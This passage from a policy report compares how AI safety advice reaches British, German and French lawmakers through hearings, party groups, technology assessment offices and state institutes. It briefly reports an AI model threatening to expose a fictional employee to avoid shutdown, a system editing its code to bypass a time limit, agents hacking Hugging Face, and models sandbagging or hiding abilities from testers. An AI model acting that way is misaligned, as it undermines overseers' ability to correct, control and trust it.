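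In his reply, McDonald described the safeguards in detail but explained less of the judgement behind them. He named the code and the official who had approved the arrangement, but did not include the assessment itself or describe a conflict that the government would consider too serious to manage. He left the questions about AI safety for Narayan to answer separately, and asked his officials to review how the new department handles conflicts of interest.

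Clifford decided to leave two days after Onwurah's letter, but no law has yet resolved her committee's 2024 complaint about access to models. A select committee can apparently put pressure on a person much faster than it can change a policy. Publicity threatened Clifford's reputation and ARIA's, whereas ministers who delayed a bill on model testing could put some of the blame on colleagues, companies and the parliamentary timetable.

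The Lords Communications and Digital Committee had already warned of regulatory capture, in which companies gain too much influence over the rules that govern them. In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), it asked for stronger governance and transparency at the AI institute and its parent department. Safeguards for serving officials would not cover cases like that of Lord Booth-Smith, a member of the House of Lords and Rishi Sunak's former chief of staff in Downing Street, who represented Anthropic before Byrne's committee. He could vote on the new AI laws that the MPs questioned him about. Peers may hold outside jobs if they declare them, but the rules of the House forbid them to promote an employer's interests there for pay.

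## What part do parties play in bringing AI safety advice to the Bundestag?

Almost every member of the Bundestag belongs to their party's parliamentary group. (The CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, share one.) Each group picks a few members to specialise in a subject such as digital policy, and the others usually vote as these specialists advise. An AI safety expert who convinces a group's digital policy spokesperson may therefore gain several dozen votes, whereas convincing a member of the US Congress gains one.

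The CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD) govern in coalition and hold 328 of the 630 seats. They have agreed to vote together, so a proposal from the far-right AfD, the Greens or the Left has little chance unless both governing groups adopt it. The parliamentary groups also use state money to employ policy advisers, who do much of the work that committee staff do in the US Congress. The Bundestag committees' own secretariats mainly organise meetings.

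The Bundestag has less to decide on frontier AI than Congress does, because the EU AI Act regulates the most capable models directly. In a written answer to parliament, *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (Bundesregierung, 2025), the federal government said that the European Commission's AI Office supervises these models and that the government planned no national rules alongside EU law. The Bundestag still decides who enforces the rest of the Act in Germany and how much to spend on testing and research, and it can press ministers on what to demand in Brussels. For an expert who wants compulsory tests before release, the Bundestag is mainly a way to influence one of the EU's 27 governments.

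### Who chose the experts in March 2026

When a committee takes the lead on a bill, a quarter of its members can force it to hold a public hearing. The parliamentary groups then propose experts, roughly in proportion to their size. The Greens and the Left together hold slightly less than a quarter of the seats, so they can't force a hearing without support from the AfD or a governing group, although the groups often agree to hold one.

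On 23 March 2026, the Committee on Digital Affairs and State Modernisation heard ten experts on the bill that puts the EU AI Act into practice in Germany. The footnotes in the Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen, Interessenvertreter und anderen Auskunftspersonen* (2026) show who proposed each of them.

| Proposed by | Experts | Type of organisation |
|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU (3) | Patrick Glauner, Deggendorf Institute of Technology; Robert Kilian, German AI Association; Marvin Pawelczyk, Bitkom | One university, two business associations |
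| SPD (2) | Miika Blinn, Federation of German Consumer Organisations; Lajla Fetic, appliedAI Institute for Europe | Consumer association, non-profit AI institute |
| Greens (1) | Jonas Botta, German Research Institute for Public Administration | Public research institute |
| Left (1) | Pia Sombetzki, AlgorithmWatch | Campaign and research organisation |
| AfD (0) | None | None |
| Whole committee (3) | Klaus Müller, Federal Network Agency; Claudia Plattner, Federal Office for Information Security (BSI); Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, data protection commissioner | Federal authorities |

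None of the ten held a post specialising in frontier AI safety. Plattner probably came closest, because the BSI is responsible for cybersecurity and studies weaknesses in AI systems. In its written statement, *Stellungnahme des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik zur öffentlichen Anhörung* (2026), the BSI welcomed the bill. The committee had little reason to look for a specialist in loss of control, since the bill mostly concerned which German authorities would supervise AI products.

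The choices fit the parties fairly well. The CDU/CSU, which has close ties to business, gave two of its three places to business associations. The Left proposed AlgorithmWatch, which studies how automated decisions affect people. Six days before the hearing, the party had introduced a motion, *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (Lemke, Bünger and colleagues, 2026), which asked the Bundestag to take the social risks of AI applications seriously. The AfD, the second-largest group, proposed none of the ten.

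The result looks much like Jasanoff's account of Germany, in which people trust a body that represents every relevant interest. Business, consumers, researchers, campaigners and the authorities were all represented. But the method balances the parties' concerns, which may not include every serious risk. If no parliamentary group cares much about loss of control, none will nominate an expert on it. This is a particular problem for the small groups, which had one expert each. In Washington, a single committee chair can invite an unusual witness without giving up anything important.

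The hearing gives modest support to the expectation that most of the experts who advise the Bundestag are publicly funded. Excluding the two business associations and the three officials leaves five experts, three of them funded mostly with public money. Glauner and Botta work for public institutions, and the federal government provides most of the consumer federation's budget. The other two, AlgorithmWatch and the appliedAI Institute, get at least part of their money from private foundations. However, this is a tiny sample from a hearing on a different part of AI policy.

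The experts also came late in the process. The version of the government's bill that the Bundestag printed before the hearing already set out eight new posts for the office that develops technical tools for the security agencies, at a staff cost of €872,000 a year.

In June, the committee recommended an amended version. According to its report to the Bundestag, the CDU/CSU and SPD voted for it, the AfD and the Greens voted against, and the Left abstained. The two governing groups added a resolution asking the government to check regularly how practical the Federal Network Agency's advice services are. The bill came up for its final debate and vote on 11 June (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*). The governing groups had invited five of the seven party-chosen experts and also had enough votes to decide the outcome.

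### Are the party foundations a real route?

The main party foundations are the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (CDU), the Hanns Seidel Foundation (CSU), the Friedrich Ebert Foundation (SPD), the Heinrich Böll Foundation (Greens) and the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation (Left). The Friedrich Naumann Foundation is close to the liberal FDP, which lost all its Bundestag seats in 2025. Most of these organizations are legally registered associations, not foundations. In 1986 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the state could fund the foundations if they stayed independent of their parties and didn't campaign for them.

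The federal budget gives the party foundations close to €700 million a year, far more than Horizon or any other AI fellowship programme has ever had. However, most of this pays for projects abroad and scholarships. Only about a fifth is general funding for their work at home, such as political education, research and conferences. The AfD's Desiderius Erasmus Foundation went to court over its exclusion from this money. In 2023 the court ruled that the Bundestag could not exclude it without a law, and later that year the Bundestag passed one requiring funded foundations to support the democratic constitution.

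Party foundations help members of parliament by publishing papers, organising private discussions with experts and arranging study trips. Their offices in Washington and Brussels can also introduce members to people they would not otherwise meet. A researcher who writes a paper for the Adenauer Foundation can expect Christian Democrats to read it with some goodwill. The foundations also have time between elections to get a proposal, such as one for a stronger testing institute, into a party's programme for 2029 and then into a coalition agreement.

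The foundations could plausibly bring AI safety advice to the Bundestag, but there is little evidence so far that they do. They have published a good deal on AI since 2025, mostly about jobs, disinformation, Europe's technological independence and competition with the United States and China. None of the ten experts in March came from a foundation. Neither did any of the speakers at the two 2026 events on severe AI risks whose programmes are described below, including the event organised by a Green member. Foundations often work in private, so their absence from public events doesn't prove they have no influence. But an expert with limited time should probably start with the groups' own specialists.

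A common criticism is that the foundations only ask questions that suit their party's existing programme. If so, they will be better at advancing a concern the party already has than at introducing a new one. A Böll Foundation paper on the rights of people harmed by AI would need little explanation inside the Greens. Anyone proposing a paper on models that hide their abilities from testers would first have to persuade the foundation's own staff that this is a political subject.

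### How a defence committee got a study on AI and bioweapons

The Bundestag also has advisers whom no single party chooses. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology runs the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which began work in 1990, and the Bundestag's research committee supervises it. The committee has 30 members, covers AI among other technologies and holds most of its ordinary meetings in private, according to its web page, *Ausschuss für Forschung, Technologie, Raumfahrt und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2025).

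Any committee or parliamentary group can suggest a subject for TAB. A panel with one member from each group considers the suggestions and tries to reach agreement, and the research committee then decides. A full study usually takes one to two years, including the committee's approval of the final text. Outside experts can suggest a study to a member but can't commission one. They can later contribute to the study as reviewers or as authors of background papers.

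In 2026 TAB completed a report on whether AI could help people develop or use biological weapons, a subject the defence committee had requested. The research committee then held a public discussion of the results on 8 July. The programme for the discussion, the Bundestag's *Biotechnologie und künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), lists two questions: whether AI and biotechnology together could make new weapons possible or existing ones easier to make and use, and how to reduce the risks without restricting useful research too much.

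After a ten-minute summary by the project leader, Harald König, five experts gave short talks:

- Roman Wölfel, head of the German armed forces' microbiology institute, on how biological weapons work in theory and in practice
- Jasper Götting, head of AI research at SecureBio in Massachusetts, on dangerous knowledge in AI models
- Lukas Milles, who leads a research group at the University of Munich and a Max Planck institute, on designing proteins with AI
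- Janika Schmitt of Sentinel Bio in Washington, on ways to reduce the risks
- Una Jakob of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, on preventing the spread of biological weapons

Here the Bundestag heard the kind of AI safety expertise that was missing in March. Three of the five speakers worked for publicly funded German institutions. The two who dealt most directly with what AI models can do and how to make misuse harder came from American non-profits that depend on private donors. TAB can apparently bring in such people without any group giving up a place for them.

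AI's effect on biological weapons also had the advantage of fitting the work of existing institutions. Germany already has a defence committee, a military laboratory and peace researchers who worry about biological weapons, and AI only changes a danger they know. Loss of control over AI has no comparable institutions, so an expert on it might do better to connect it to a subject that a committee already handles, such as attacks on power grids or the reliability of military systems.

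TAB's weakness is that it works slowly. A study that began in 2024 would have started with models that could help an amateur far less than those of 2026. The public discussion partly makes up for this, because speakers can add what they have learned since the study was finished. But on 8 July, the five talks and the members' questions had to fit into 70 minutes.

### The AI commission of 2018 to 2020

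For larger subjects, the Bundestag can set up a study commission (*Enquete-Kommission*), in which members of parliament and outside experts have equal rights to speak. The parliamentary groups choose the experts, roughly in proportion to their size. A quarter of the Bundestag's members can demand a commission.

In 2018 the Bundestag set up a study commission (Enquete-Kommission) on artificial intelligence, with 19 members of parliament and 19 experts. The commission split into smaller groups on subjects such as health, work and the economy, and presented a report of some 800 pages in autumn 2020. Members who disagreed with the majority could add their own statements to the report.

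The commission had almost finished its work when OpenAI described GPT-3, an early large language model, in mid-2020, and ChatGPT came out two years later. The commission therefore spent most of its time on AI that recognises images, sorts applications or predicts when a machine will break.

Its more lasting product was probably the contact between its members. Over two years of meetings, experts and politicians got to know each other well enough to call when something new happens. Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom, Germany's main digital industry association, was one of the experts, and in June 2026 she spoke for Bitkom on a national AI safety institute. Another was Antonio Krüger, who heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). The government later appointed him as Germany's representative among the 96 experts who worked on the first *International AI Safety Report*, according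 to idw, a German science news service.

The Bundestag still uses study commissions. Its current commission on the Covid pandemic scheduled a hearing for November on scientific advice, crisis communication and the media (Bundestag's *Anhörung*, 2026). A new commission on AI would need support beyond the Greens and the Left, who together are again just short of the required quarter of members. If the Bundestag sets one up, short reports every few months would be more useful than another 800-page report.

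### What members learn by asking the government

A group can also send the government a list of written questions, called a *Kleine Anfrage* (minor inquiry). The government should reply within two weeks, though it often takes longer, and the Bundestag publishes the answer. Opposition groups use these inquiries frequently because they need nobody else's consent to submit one.

In summer 2025 the AfD sent the government at least 30 questions about AI systems that act on their own. The questions drew on two reports from technology news sites. One described how, in a test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 had threatened to reveal a fictional employee's secrets to avoid being shut down. The other described how a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI had changed its own code to get around a time limit. The AfD wanted more money for research on safe AI, better-equipped authorities and national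 guidelines for systems that can modify themselves. It also asked whether the government was considering a temporary ban on developing such systems.

The Bundesregierung replied that it had no further information on the Claude test. For the risks of general-purpose models, it relied on several sources but named only the *International AI Safety Report*. Ministers made modest use of the report in parliament, to answer members rather than to write a law.

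Some of the answers were more informative. The government said it had spent about €9.4 million on interdisciplinary projects on safe and responsible AI in 2023 and €7.9 million in 2024, in addition to €50 million a year for five university AI centres whose work includes such research. Other answers gave almost no information. The members asked which authorities would supervise AI, how the government would train their staff and how they would cooperate with European bodies. For most of these questions, the government referred them to an earlier answer, in which it had said only that ministries were still discussing the draft law.

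The AfD has continued to ask questions about AI. In August, Jünger and Rupp (2026) asked about AI agents in the federal administration in *Agentische KI und vollständige Verwaltungsentscheidungsprozesse in der Bundesverwaltung*. In October, the AfD group asked about Anthropic's model Mythos and its ability to quickly find security flaws in existing code (Bundestag's *AfD fragt nach Risiken und Grenzen großer KI-Sprachmodelle*, 2026).

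The AfD has shown a steady interest in AI safety, but the other parliamentary groups refuse on principle to work with it. An AI safety expert who regularly helped it write questions might therefore lose the trust of the parties that can pass a law. It is safer for experts to publish good questions, with technical background, where every group can use them. Specific questions would also be harder for the government to avoid. It could answer a question about its plans for autonomous AI with generalities, but "Which unreleased models has a German authority examined this year?" has a definite answer.

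A written answer from October 2026 suggests that the government's position had changed. Fifteen months earlier, it had mainly referred to the EU and to reports by others. According to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026), the government now saw a need for more research on the safety of powerful AI, was building its own ability to assess advanced models independently, and supported common safety standards.

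### Autumn 2026

The Greens did most to get AI safety onto the Bundestag's agenda that autumn. In late September they requested a topical debate (a short debate on a current question) about AI regulation. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026) reports that speakers from several parliamentary groups thanked them for it. dpa-AFX's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026) describes members of different groups calling for more safety and for more German and European independence in AI.

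Combining these two aims makes it easier for parties to agree, but it can also draw attention away from safety. A CDU member who worries about American companies and a Green who worries about uncontrolled agents can both demand "control" over AI. A subsidy for a European model might satisfy the CDU member without addressing the Green's concern, and it could even add another developer whose models need testing.

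The research committee then held an expert discussion on 9 October about the safety of AI in the age of AI agents (Bundestag's *Fachgespräch*, 2026). For another such discussion, on research security in November 2025, the committee set aside time at the start of its meeting, and members received a list of the invited experts and at least one written statement beforehand (Bundestag's *Tagesordnung*, 2025). Because these discussions are not about a bill, experts can explain a problem before the parliamentary groups have fixed their positions. A researcher on AI agents probably has a better chance of being heard here than at a hearing on a bill, like the one in March.

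Four days later, the Green digital spokesperson, Rebecca Lenhard, hosted her own online discussion with Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament. The announcement by Notz (2026), *Online-Fachgespräch „KI außer Kontrolle?“*, complained that the big AI companies and their executives shape much of the debate on AI safety. It argued that political decisions should be based on dangers for which there is solid scientific evidence, not on the companies' sales promises or on dramatic scenarios alone.

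Both of Lenhard's guests were lawyers. Silja Vöneky, a professor of international law in Freiburg, has written about how law should deal with catastrophic risks. Michael Kolain is head of policy at the Centre for Digital Rights and Democracy. On the same day in London, Byrne's committee questioned former OpenAI employees and the companies themselves. The Greens' hour had a different purpose, and it brought together a national spokesperson and a European lawmaker who can work on the AI Act. Still, lawyers alone can't tell members whether a company's safety tests are any good.

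At the end of October, the Greens presented a motion asking the government to strengthen state oversight of powerful and increasingly autonomous AI and to push for binding safety requirements (Bundestag's *Grüne fordern strengere Sicherheitsvorgaben für KI*, 2026). The Bundestag scheduled a half-hour first debate for 13 November, after which the motion was to go to committee (Hausding, 2026, *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz*). The motion is not a bill, so by adopting it the Bundestag would only be asking the government to act. Governing groups usually vote down opposition motions, sometimes after borrowing parts of them.

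The motion matters more as a sign of how quickly one party can change its emphasis. In July the Greens had introduced another motion on AI, which called for strong European AI companies, wider use of AI in the economy and help for citizens to use it safely. Its passage on protection covered fundamental rights, consumers, personal data, discrimination and the need for strong supervisory authorities. By October the group was concentrating on the dangers of the most capable systems. The news that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face came in between and may well have contributed to the change, as may the German and European experts the group consulted.

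### Whom could the groups call?

Germany has more people who can advise on AI safety than the March hearing suggests. The DFKI is the largest and best-known institute for AI research, but it works mostly on applications. The CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken studies attacks on AI systems, and researchers at the Max Planck and ELLIS institutes in Tübingen test the safety of language models. In Berlin, the think tank interface advises on technology policy, including AI. The KIRA Center, a much smaller think tank, focuses on severe risks, and its founder Daniel Privitera was one of the two lead writers of the first *International AI Safety Report*. ControlAI has also started briefing members of the Bundestag.

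Bitkom, whose members include the German branches of large American technology companies, is more prominent in Berlin than any of these. Its expert attended the March hearing as the CDU/CSU's nominee. In June 2026 Bitkom also published *AI Security Institute*, a detailed plan for a German counterpart to the British institute. It wants the digital ministry to lead, with the chancellery and the interior and defence ministries involved, and it wants the new body not to duplicate the work of the BSI and the Federal Network Agency.

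When the government moved to found such an institute that month, Bitkom welcomed the decision and asked for a separate research mandate, so that the institute could give the government a clear picture of frontier models. This advice is useful, but Bitkom, as an industry association, also has an interest in an institute that does research and doesn't regulate.

The plan could give lawmakers a chance to shape the institute. German rules generally forbid institutes that depend on federal money from paying staff more than comparable civil servants, which would make it hard to compete with AI companies for specialists. Bitkom therefore wants a law that creates an exception and later gives the institute access to classified information. If the government follows this advice, the Bundestag will have to vote on the institute. Members could then insist that it report to them every few months and answer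 committees' technical questions directly, which British MPs can't demand of the British institute. Experts who want the Bundestag to have independent advice on frontier AI should propose these requirements to the governing parties' parliamentary groups before the law is drafted.

### What agreement gains and costs

The CDU/CSU and SPD have very different voters, so a safety institute that both support would probably survive a change of chancellor. Agreement between parties also helps protect TAB's reports, because a parliamentary group that helped choose the subject can't easily dismiss the result as propaganda. Experts who advise the Bundestag also spend less time than Horizon's fellows in Washington defending themselves against accusations that they serve a party or a donor.

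The main drawback of seeking agreement is delay. The AI Act required member states to name their supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025. Less than two weeks before that date, the German ministries were still negotiating over the draft law, and the Bundestag didn't vote until the following June. An early election in February 2025 caused part of the delay, but more than ten months is still a long time given how fast frontier AI develops.

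Compromise also favours risks that everybody recognises, as it does in the joint reports of German research institutes. The parties can agree fairly easily that a new law should help small companies understand their duties, as the committee's resolution on advice services shows. But when the ministries negotiate, each can remove what it dislikes, and mentions of a catastrophic risk are easy to remove if no ministry's budget covers it.

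The Bundestag moves much faster when one group can act alone. The Greens took about seven weeks to go from a topical debate to their own motion in the chamber, and the AfD can send questions whenever it likes. These steps don't change the law, but they let experts put new findings before members while the slower process continues. The safest arrangement would be a law that lets a German institute revise its own tests and requires it to explain the changes to a committee. The parties would then have to agree only once, on who does the testing, rather than each time the models improve.

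## Does AI safety advice reach French lawmakers mainly through the state?

The French government launched the national institute for AI evaluation and security (INESIA) in January 2025 by linking four existing public bodies. This took no new law, so neither the National Assembly nor the Senate had to approve it. More than a year later, in 2026, Germany was still planning its own AI safety institute.

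This fits Campbell and Pedersen's account of France, in which state-funded research bodies, appointed commissions and officials trained at a few elite schools supply most policy ideas. If AI policy works the same way, a deputy who wants to understand the dangers of frontier AI will mostly hear from people the government funds, appoints or employs.

### How the state's hold loosened

The old network of officials and ministers' advisers began to lose its hold on policy advice around 1980. According to *Policy ideas through the prism of knowledge regimes and framing*, Campbell and Pedersen trace the change to globalisation and the end of the long post-war boom. In 1981 the state helped found the OFCE, an economic institute at the university Sciences Po that could contradict the finance ministry's forecasts. In 1997 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin created a council of academic economists to advise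 him. The Institut Montaigne, a think tank funded by companies, opened in 2000.

Ministers now had a wider range of advice, but they still chose or funded many of the people who gave it. Some of the advice also became more political. The review groups France with the United States as a country where policy ideas often fit a party's goals. This is hard to reconcile with the 2008 scheme, which describes France as technocratic and non-partisan. The two descriptions probably apply to different organisations, since a think tank can take sides more easily than a state laboratory.

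### A deputy writes the first AI strategy

In September 2017 Prime Minister Édouard Philippe asked Cédric Villani to propose a national strategy for AI. Villani had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and had just become a deputy for President Emmanuel Macron's party. A French prime minister can give a member of parliament such a mission for up to six months.

SNCS-FSU (2026), a researchers' union, lists four co-authors of the March 2018 report, none of whom came from an AI company. Marc Schoenauer worked at Inria, the state's research institute for digital science. Yann Bonnet, Charly Berthet and Anne-Charlotte Cornut worked for the national digital council, an advisory body whose secretariat published the report.

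The report appeared two years before GPT-3 and dealt with biased algorithms, opaque decisions and autonomous weapons much more than with loss of control. Macron adopted its main ideas almost at once. He promised €1.5 billion over five years, and the state set up interdisciplinary AI institutes in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and Nice. Cour des comptes (2025), the national audit court, later found that research had advanced but that the state had barely carried out some other priorities, including training.

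Villani was a lawmaker, but his report mattered because the prime minister had assigned it to him. A deputy with the same ideas but no such assignment would have had to persuade a minister first.

### The AI commission of 2024

The government appointed a larger group in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT came out. Its chairs were the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure (ENS), an elite school for scientists and scholars. The Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Our AI* (2024) lists 13 other members, at least three of whom worked for companies that build large AI models:

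- Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI
- Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta
- Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind

A fourth, the former digital minister Cédric O, advised Mistral and owned shares in it. Other members came from large French companies, universities, a trade union and the digital council, and two came from Inria. None was known mainly for work on severe AI risks. Employees of AI companies helped write the recommendations in Paris, whereas Byrne's committee in London questioned the companies as witnesses.

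The Artificial Intelligence Commission met every Friday, heard about 600 people, consulted some 7,000 members of the public through an app, and reported to Macron in March 2024. In its summary, it dismissed "horror scenarios" and said that today's AI systems would not lead to the end of humanity. It was more careful in the full report, where it called an existential threat hypothetical and said that the idea should not dominate policy but warranted vigilance. It therefore concluded that France should be able to evaluate the most advanced systems and anticipate new risks.

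The full report also said that generative AI did not appear to make biological or chemical weapons easier to produce than an online search did. A RAND study from early 2024 supported this, but it could only test the models available then. A reader who relied on the commission's claim two years later would have been badly out of date.

Some of the 25 recommendations did much better than others.

| Proposal | What followed |
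|---|---|
| Public "AI cafés" where people can discuss the technology | The government adopted the idea and the name |
| Capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems | INESIA, launched in January 2025 |
| €5 billion of public money a year for five years | The state invested €1.1 billion in the 2023–2025 phase of its strategy |
| An international fund for public-interest AI, with €500 million a year | Current AI, a partnership launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with $400 million in initial pledges |
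| A World AI Organization that sets binding standards | Not founded by the New Delhi summit of February 2026 |

The investment figure comes from the Cour des comptes. The cafés and INESIA both appear in the French government's *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), a plan that calls the institute a first in Europe, although Britain's was more than a year older. The commission may not be the only reason France created INESIA. Britain and the United States already had such institutes, and France was about to host a summit where their staff would meet.

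Still, a group that considered existential risk hypothetical recommended building the capacity to test for it, and the government acted on this within a year. An AI safety expert in Paris may only need to argue that France should be able to test for the risk itself, without convincing officials that a catastrophe is likely.

Parliament heard about the report two weeks after Macron received it. OPECST's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), the record of the meeting, lists 21 senators and two deputies as present, an imbalance partly due to a Senate delegation co-hosting. Members asked about investment, health data, the French language, deepfakes and rural areas, but nobody asked about loss of control or biological weapons. When a deputy asked who would ensure the recommendations were carried out, Bouverot put the question back to the deputy and suggested a review every six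 months. The senator chairing the meeting replied that the commission could also look into this itself. Macron later made Bouverot his envoy for the Paris summit, so she could pursue the proposals from inside the executive.

### INESIA, Inria and the digital council

INESIA is not a separate legal entity. Its four members are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a team of data specialists that helps regulators examine digital platforms. The SGDSN, which coordinates defence and security for the prime minister, steers them jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise (DGE).

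Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) describes the institute's mission as bringing existing bodies together, which gave the government experienced staff immediately. One of them, LNE, had been evaluating AI for more than 15 years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations of systems for language, images and robotics (LNE, 2025). But checking that a robot works reliably is different from finding out whether a frontier model hides its abilities from testers. Britain hired people from Google DeepMind and OpenAI to do the latter.

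Deputies and senators do not help steer INESIA and have no right to order a test from it, but they can question the officials behind it. In April 2026 an Assembly committee heard the head of ANSSI (Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Vincent Strubel* (2026)), and a month later the defence committee heard a director of the SGDSN in a series on hybrid warfare (Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de Mme Agnès Romatet-Espagne* (2026)). As in Britain, such officials are unlikely to criticise government policy.

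Inria is easier for parliament to use, because its scientists often testify and can speak as researchers. It also has more roles than any other body in French AI. It coordinates the research part of the national strategy, helps select projects for public funding, belongs to INESIA and has set up a company to maintain and market its software. People from Inria worked on the Villani report and sat on the 2024 commission. Lawmakers who ask Inria whether the AI strategy is working are therefore consulting an organisation that helps run it.

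The Conseil national du numérique, the digital council, has advised on technology since 2011 and is now called the national council on AI and digital affairs. It describes its role as questioning digital change, helping institutions, researchers, companies and citizens talk to one another, and proposing policies. It has no laboratory and does no testing. Committees can invite its members, and the Senate's foresight delegation heard its co-chair, Gilles Babinet, in early 2024. Babinet sat on the AI commission at the time, so the senators were consulting someone who was already advising the government.

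### The office where lawmakers do the research

Parliament's own source of advice is OPECST, a joint office of 18 deputies and 18 senators that has assessed science and technology since the 1980s. Its members serve as rapporteurs for its studies, choosing the witnesses, visiting laboratories and signing the report, whereas in Britain and Germany specialists write such studies for lawmakers. A council of scientists helps the members with long studies and public hearings.

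In July 2023, the leadership of both chambers asked OPECST to study AI. Patrick Chaize, a conservative senator and one of the rapporteurs, called the request exceptional when OPECST adopted the report in November 2024. His fellow rapporteurs were Corinne Narassiguin, a Socialist senator, and Alexandre Sabatou, a deputy from the far-right Rassemblement National. A fourth, from Macron's party, had lost her seat in the snap election that summer. The Bundestag's other groups would never write a report with the AfD. At OPECST, an AI safety expert can brief a far-right member and a Socialist in the same room.

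The rapporteurs for OPECST's *ChatGPT, et après ?* (2024) heard both sides of the main scientific dispute. LeCun told them that progress would soon slow, while Yoshua Bengio thought that artificial general intelligence could arrive very quickly. The report's summary opens with the complaint that AI feeds "irrational" anxieties as much as excessive expectations. Treating fear and hype as equal mistakes is easy for a cross-party group to accept, but it does not help readers decide which fears are reasonable.

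OPECST returned to the subject with a public hearing on 2 April 2026 because some changes had come faster than its members had imagined. Its record of the hearing, *Où va l'IA ?* (2026), shows how the nine invited speakers were divided.

| Session | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Recent progress (4) | Patrick Pérez, Kyutai; Jean Ponce, ENS and New York University; Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, Inria; Laurent Simon, a professor in Bordeaux |
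| How people and companies use AI (5) | Alexis Bacot, DGE; Selma Souihel, Inria; Françoise Soulié, Hub France IA; Erwan de la Porte du Theil, Association nationale de l'intelligence artificielle; Arthur Grimonpont, Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA |

Four of the six witnesses other than the DGE official and the two business associations held posts at public institutions. This is what Campbell and Pedersen would predict for France, though it is again only one hearing. The exceptions were Grimonpont and Pérez, whose non-profit laboratory is funded by donations from business people such as the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel.

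The evidence on the speed of AI progress mostly supported Bengio's view. Gerbeau said that in a year AI had gone from the level of a mathematics student to that of a researcher. He also mentioned loss of control among the problems that AI agents raise, and said the evaluation of models and their safety was a wide-open subject.

### One safety expert among nine

The Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) is a small Paris think tank that works on major AI risks. Grimonpont, who runs its advocacy, was the last of the nine to speak, in a session mainly about helping companies adopt AI. He described four dangers: manipulation of information, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and models that behave in worrying ways, such as deliberately doing badly in tests. He said biosecurity experts estimated that AI had already made a man-made pandemic five times more likely. That number is a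 forecast and could be far off. No one had mentioned the risk of a man-made pandemic earlier in the hearing.

He recommended that Europe protect and enforce its existing laws, above all the AI Act and its rules for online platforms. He also recommended that governments attach safety conditions to large public investments in AI, and that states negotiate a binding treaty against the most dangerous uses and capabilities, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

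Narassiguin acknowledged that existential risks were still very present and that people had rather neglected them in favour of short-term ones. She then asked the panel about sovereignty, and the discussion moved on to software suppliers, staff training and the environment. At the end, Senator Stéphane Piednoir, OPECST's chair, said that nobody could stop AI. He wanted guardrails, notably for personal data and copyright, but thought going much further was unrealistic.

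Piednoir also recalled that a video about an AI that turns everything into paper clips had made a strong impression on members in 2024. Grimonpont said CeSIA had co-produced it. Raja Chatila, a roboticist on OPECST's scientific council, remarked that it showed what a stupid AI could do, and Piednoir agreed that it was a caricature. Members had remembered the video for more than a year, but evidently as an entertaining exaggeration. An account of a real test in which a model misled its examiners might have been harder to dismiss.

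The philosopher Daniel Andler, also on the scientific council, closed by criticizing the hearing itself. He said everybody there knew AI, liked it and supported its development, so they tended to confirm one another's belief that it would succeed. That is a fair criticism of most hearings on AI, and especially of this one, where the state's research institute sent two speakers. The scientific council is probably a good route into such hearings for outsiders, since its members help plan them. Chatila had told the audience in his introduction that CeSIA's subject was very important.

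### What the Assembly and the Senate have investigated

OPECST can't amend bills, and its members have to take what they learn back to the ordinary committees. Those committees have done a lot of work on AI since 2025, nearly all of it on subjects other than safety.

A few days before the Paris summit, the Assembly's foreign affairs committee invited three people to a discussion. Bouverot and a foreign ministry adviser spoke for the executive, and a lobbyist spoke for Google France (Assemblée nationale, *Table ronde, ouverte à la presse, sur le sommet de Paris*, 2025). After the summit, the committee heard the minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, on the summit's results, which included €109 billion of promised private investment (Assemblée nationale).

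The same committee later published *L'irruption de l'intelligence artificielle dans les ingérences étrangères* (David and Saint-Paul, 2025), a report on AI in foreign interference. It is the closest of the parliamentary reports to AI safety because it concerns deliberate misuse by hostile states. *Création, diffusion et acquisition des connaissances* (Chudeau and Calvez, 2026) examined education and culture for another committee. A Sénat report discussed shortages of electricity and equipment and the risk that the largest cloud companies will lock up the AI market.

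In spring 2026 an Assembly committee of inquiry studied France's dependence on foreign digital technology. Committees of inquiry last at most six months, but witnesses testify under oath and can be fined or imprisoned if they refuse to appear. British select committees have no comparable powers in practice. In May the French committee heard Mensch and Mistral's head of public affairs (Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Arthur Mensch* (2026)). The deputy chairing the hearing introduced Mistral as an exception in generative AI.

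A similar inquiry into frontier AI could require Mistral, or the French offices of American companies, to explain their safety tests under oath. Each opposition group in the Assembly can obtain one inquiry a year without the government's agreement. For an expert who wants facts from the companies, the power to hold such inquiries may be the most useful one French lawmakers have.

### CeSIA and the large think tanks

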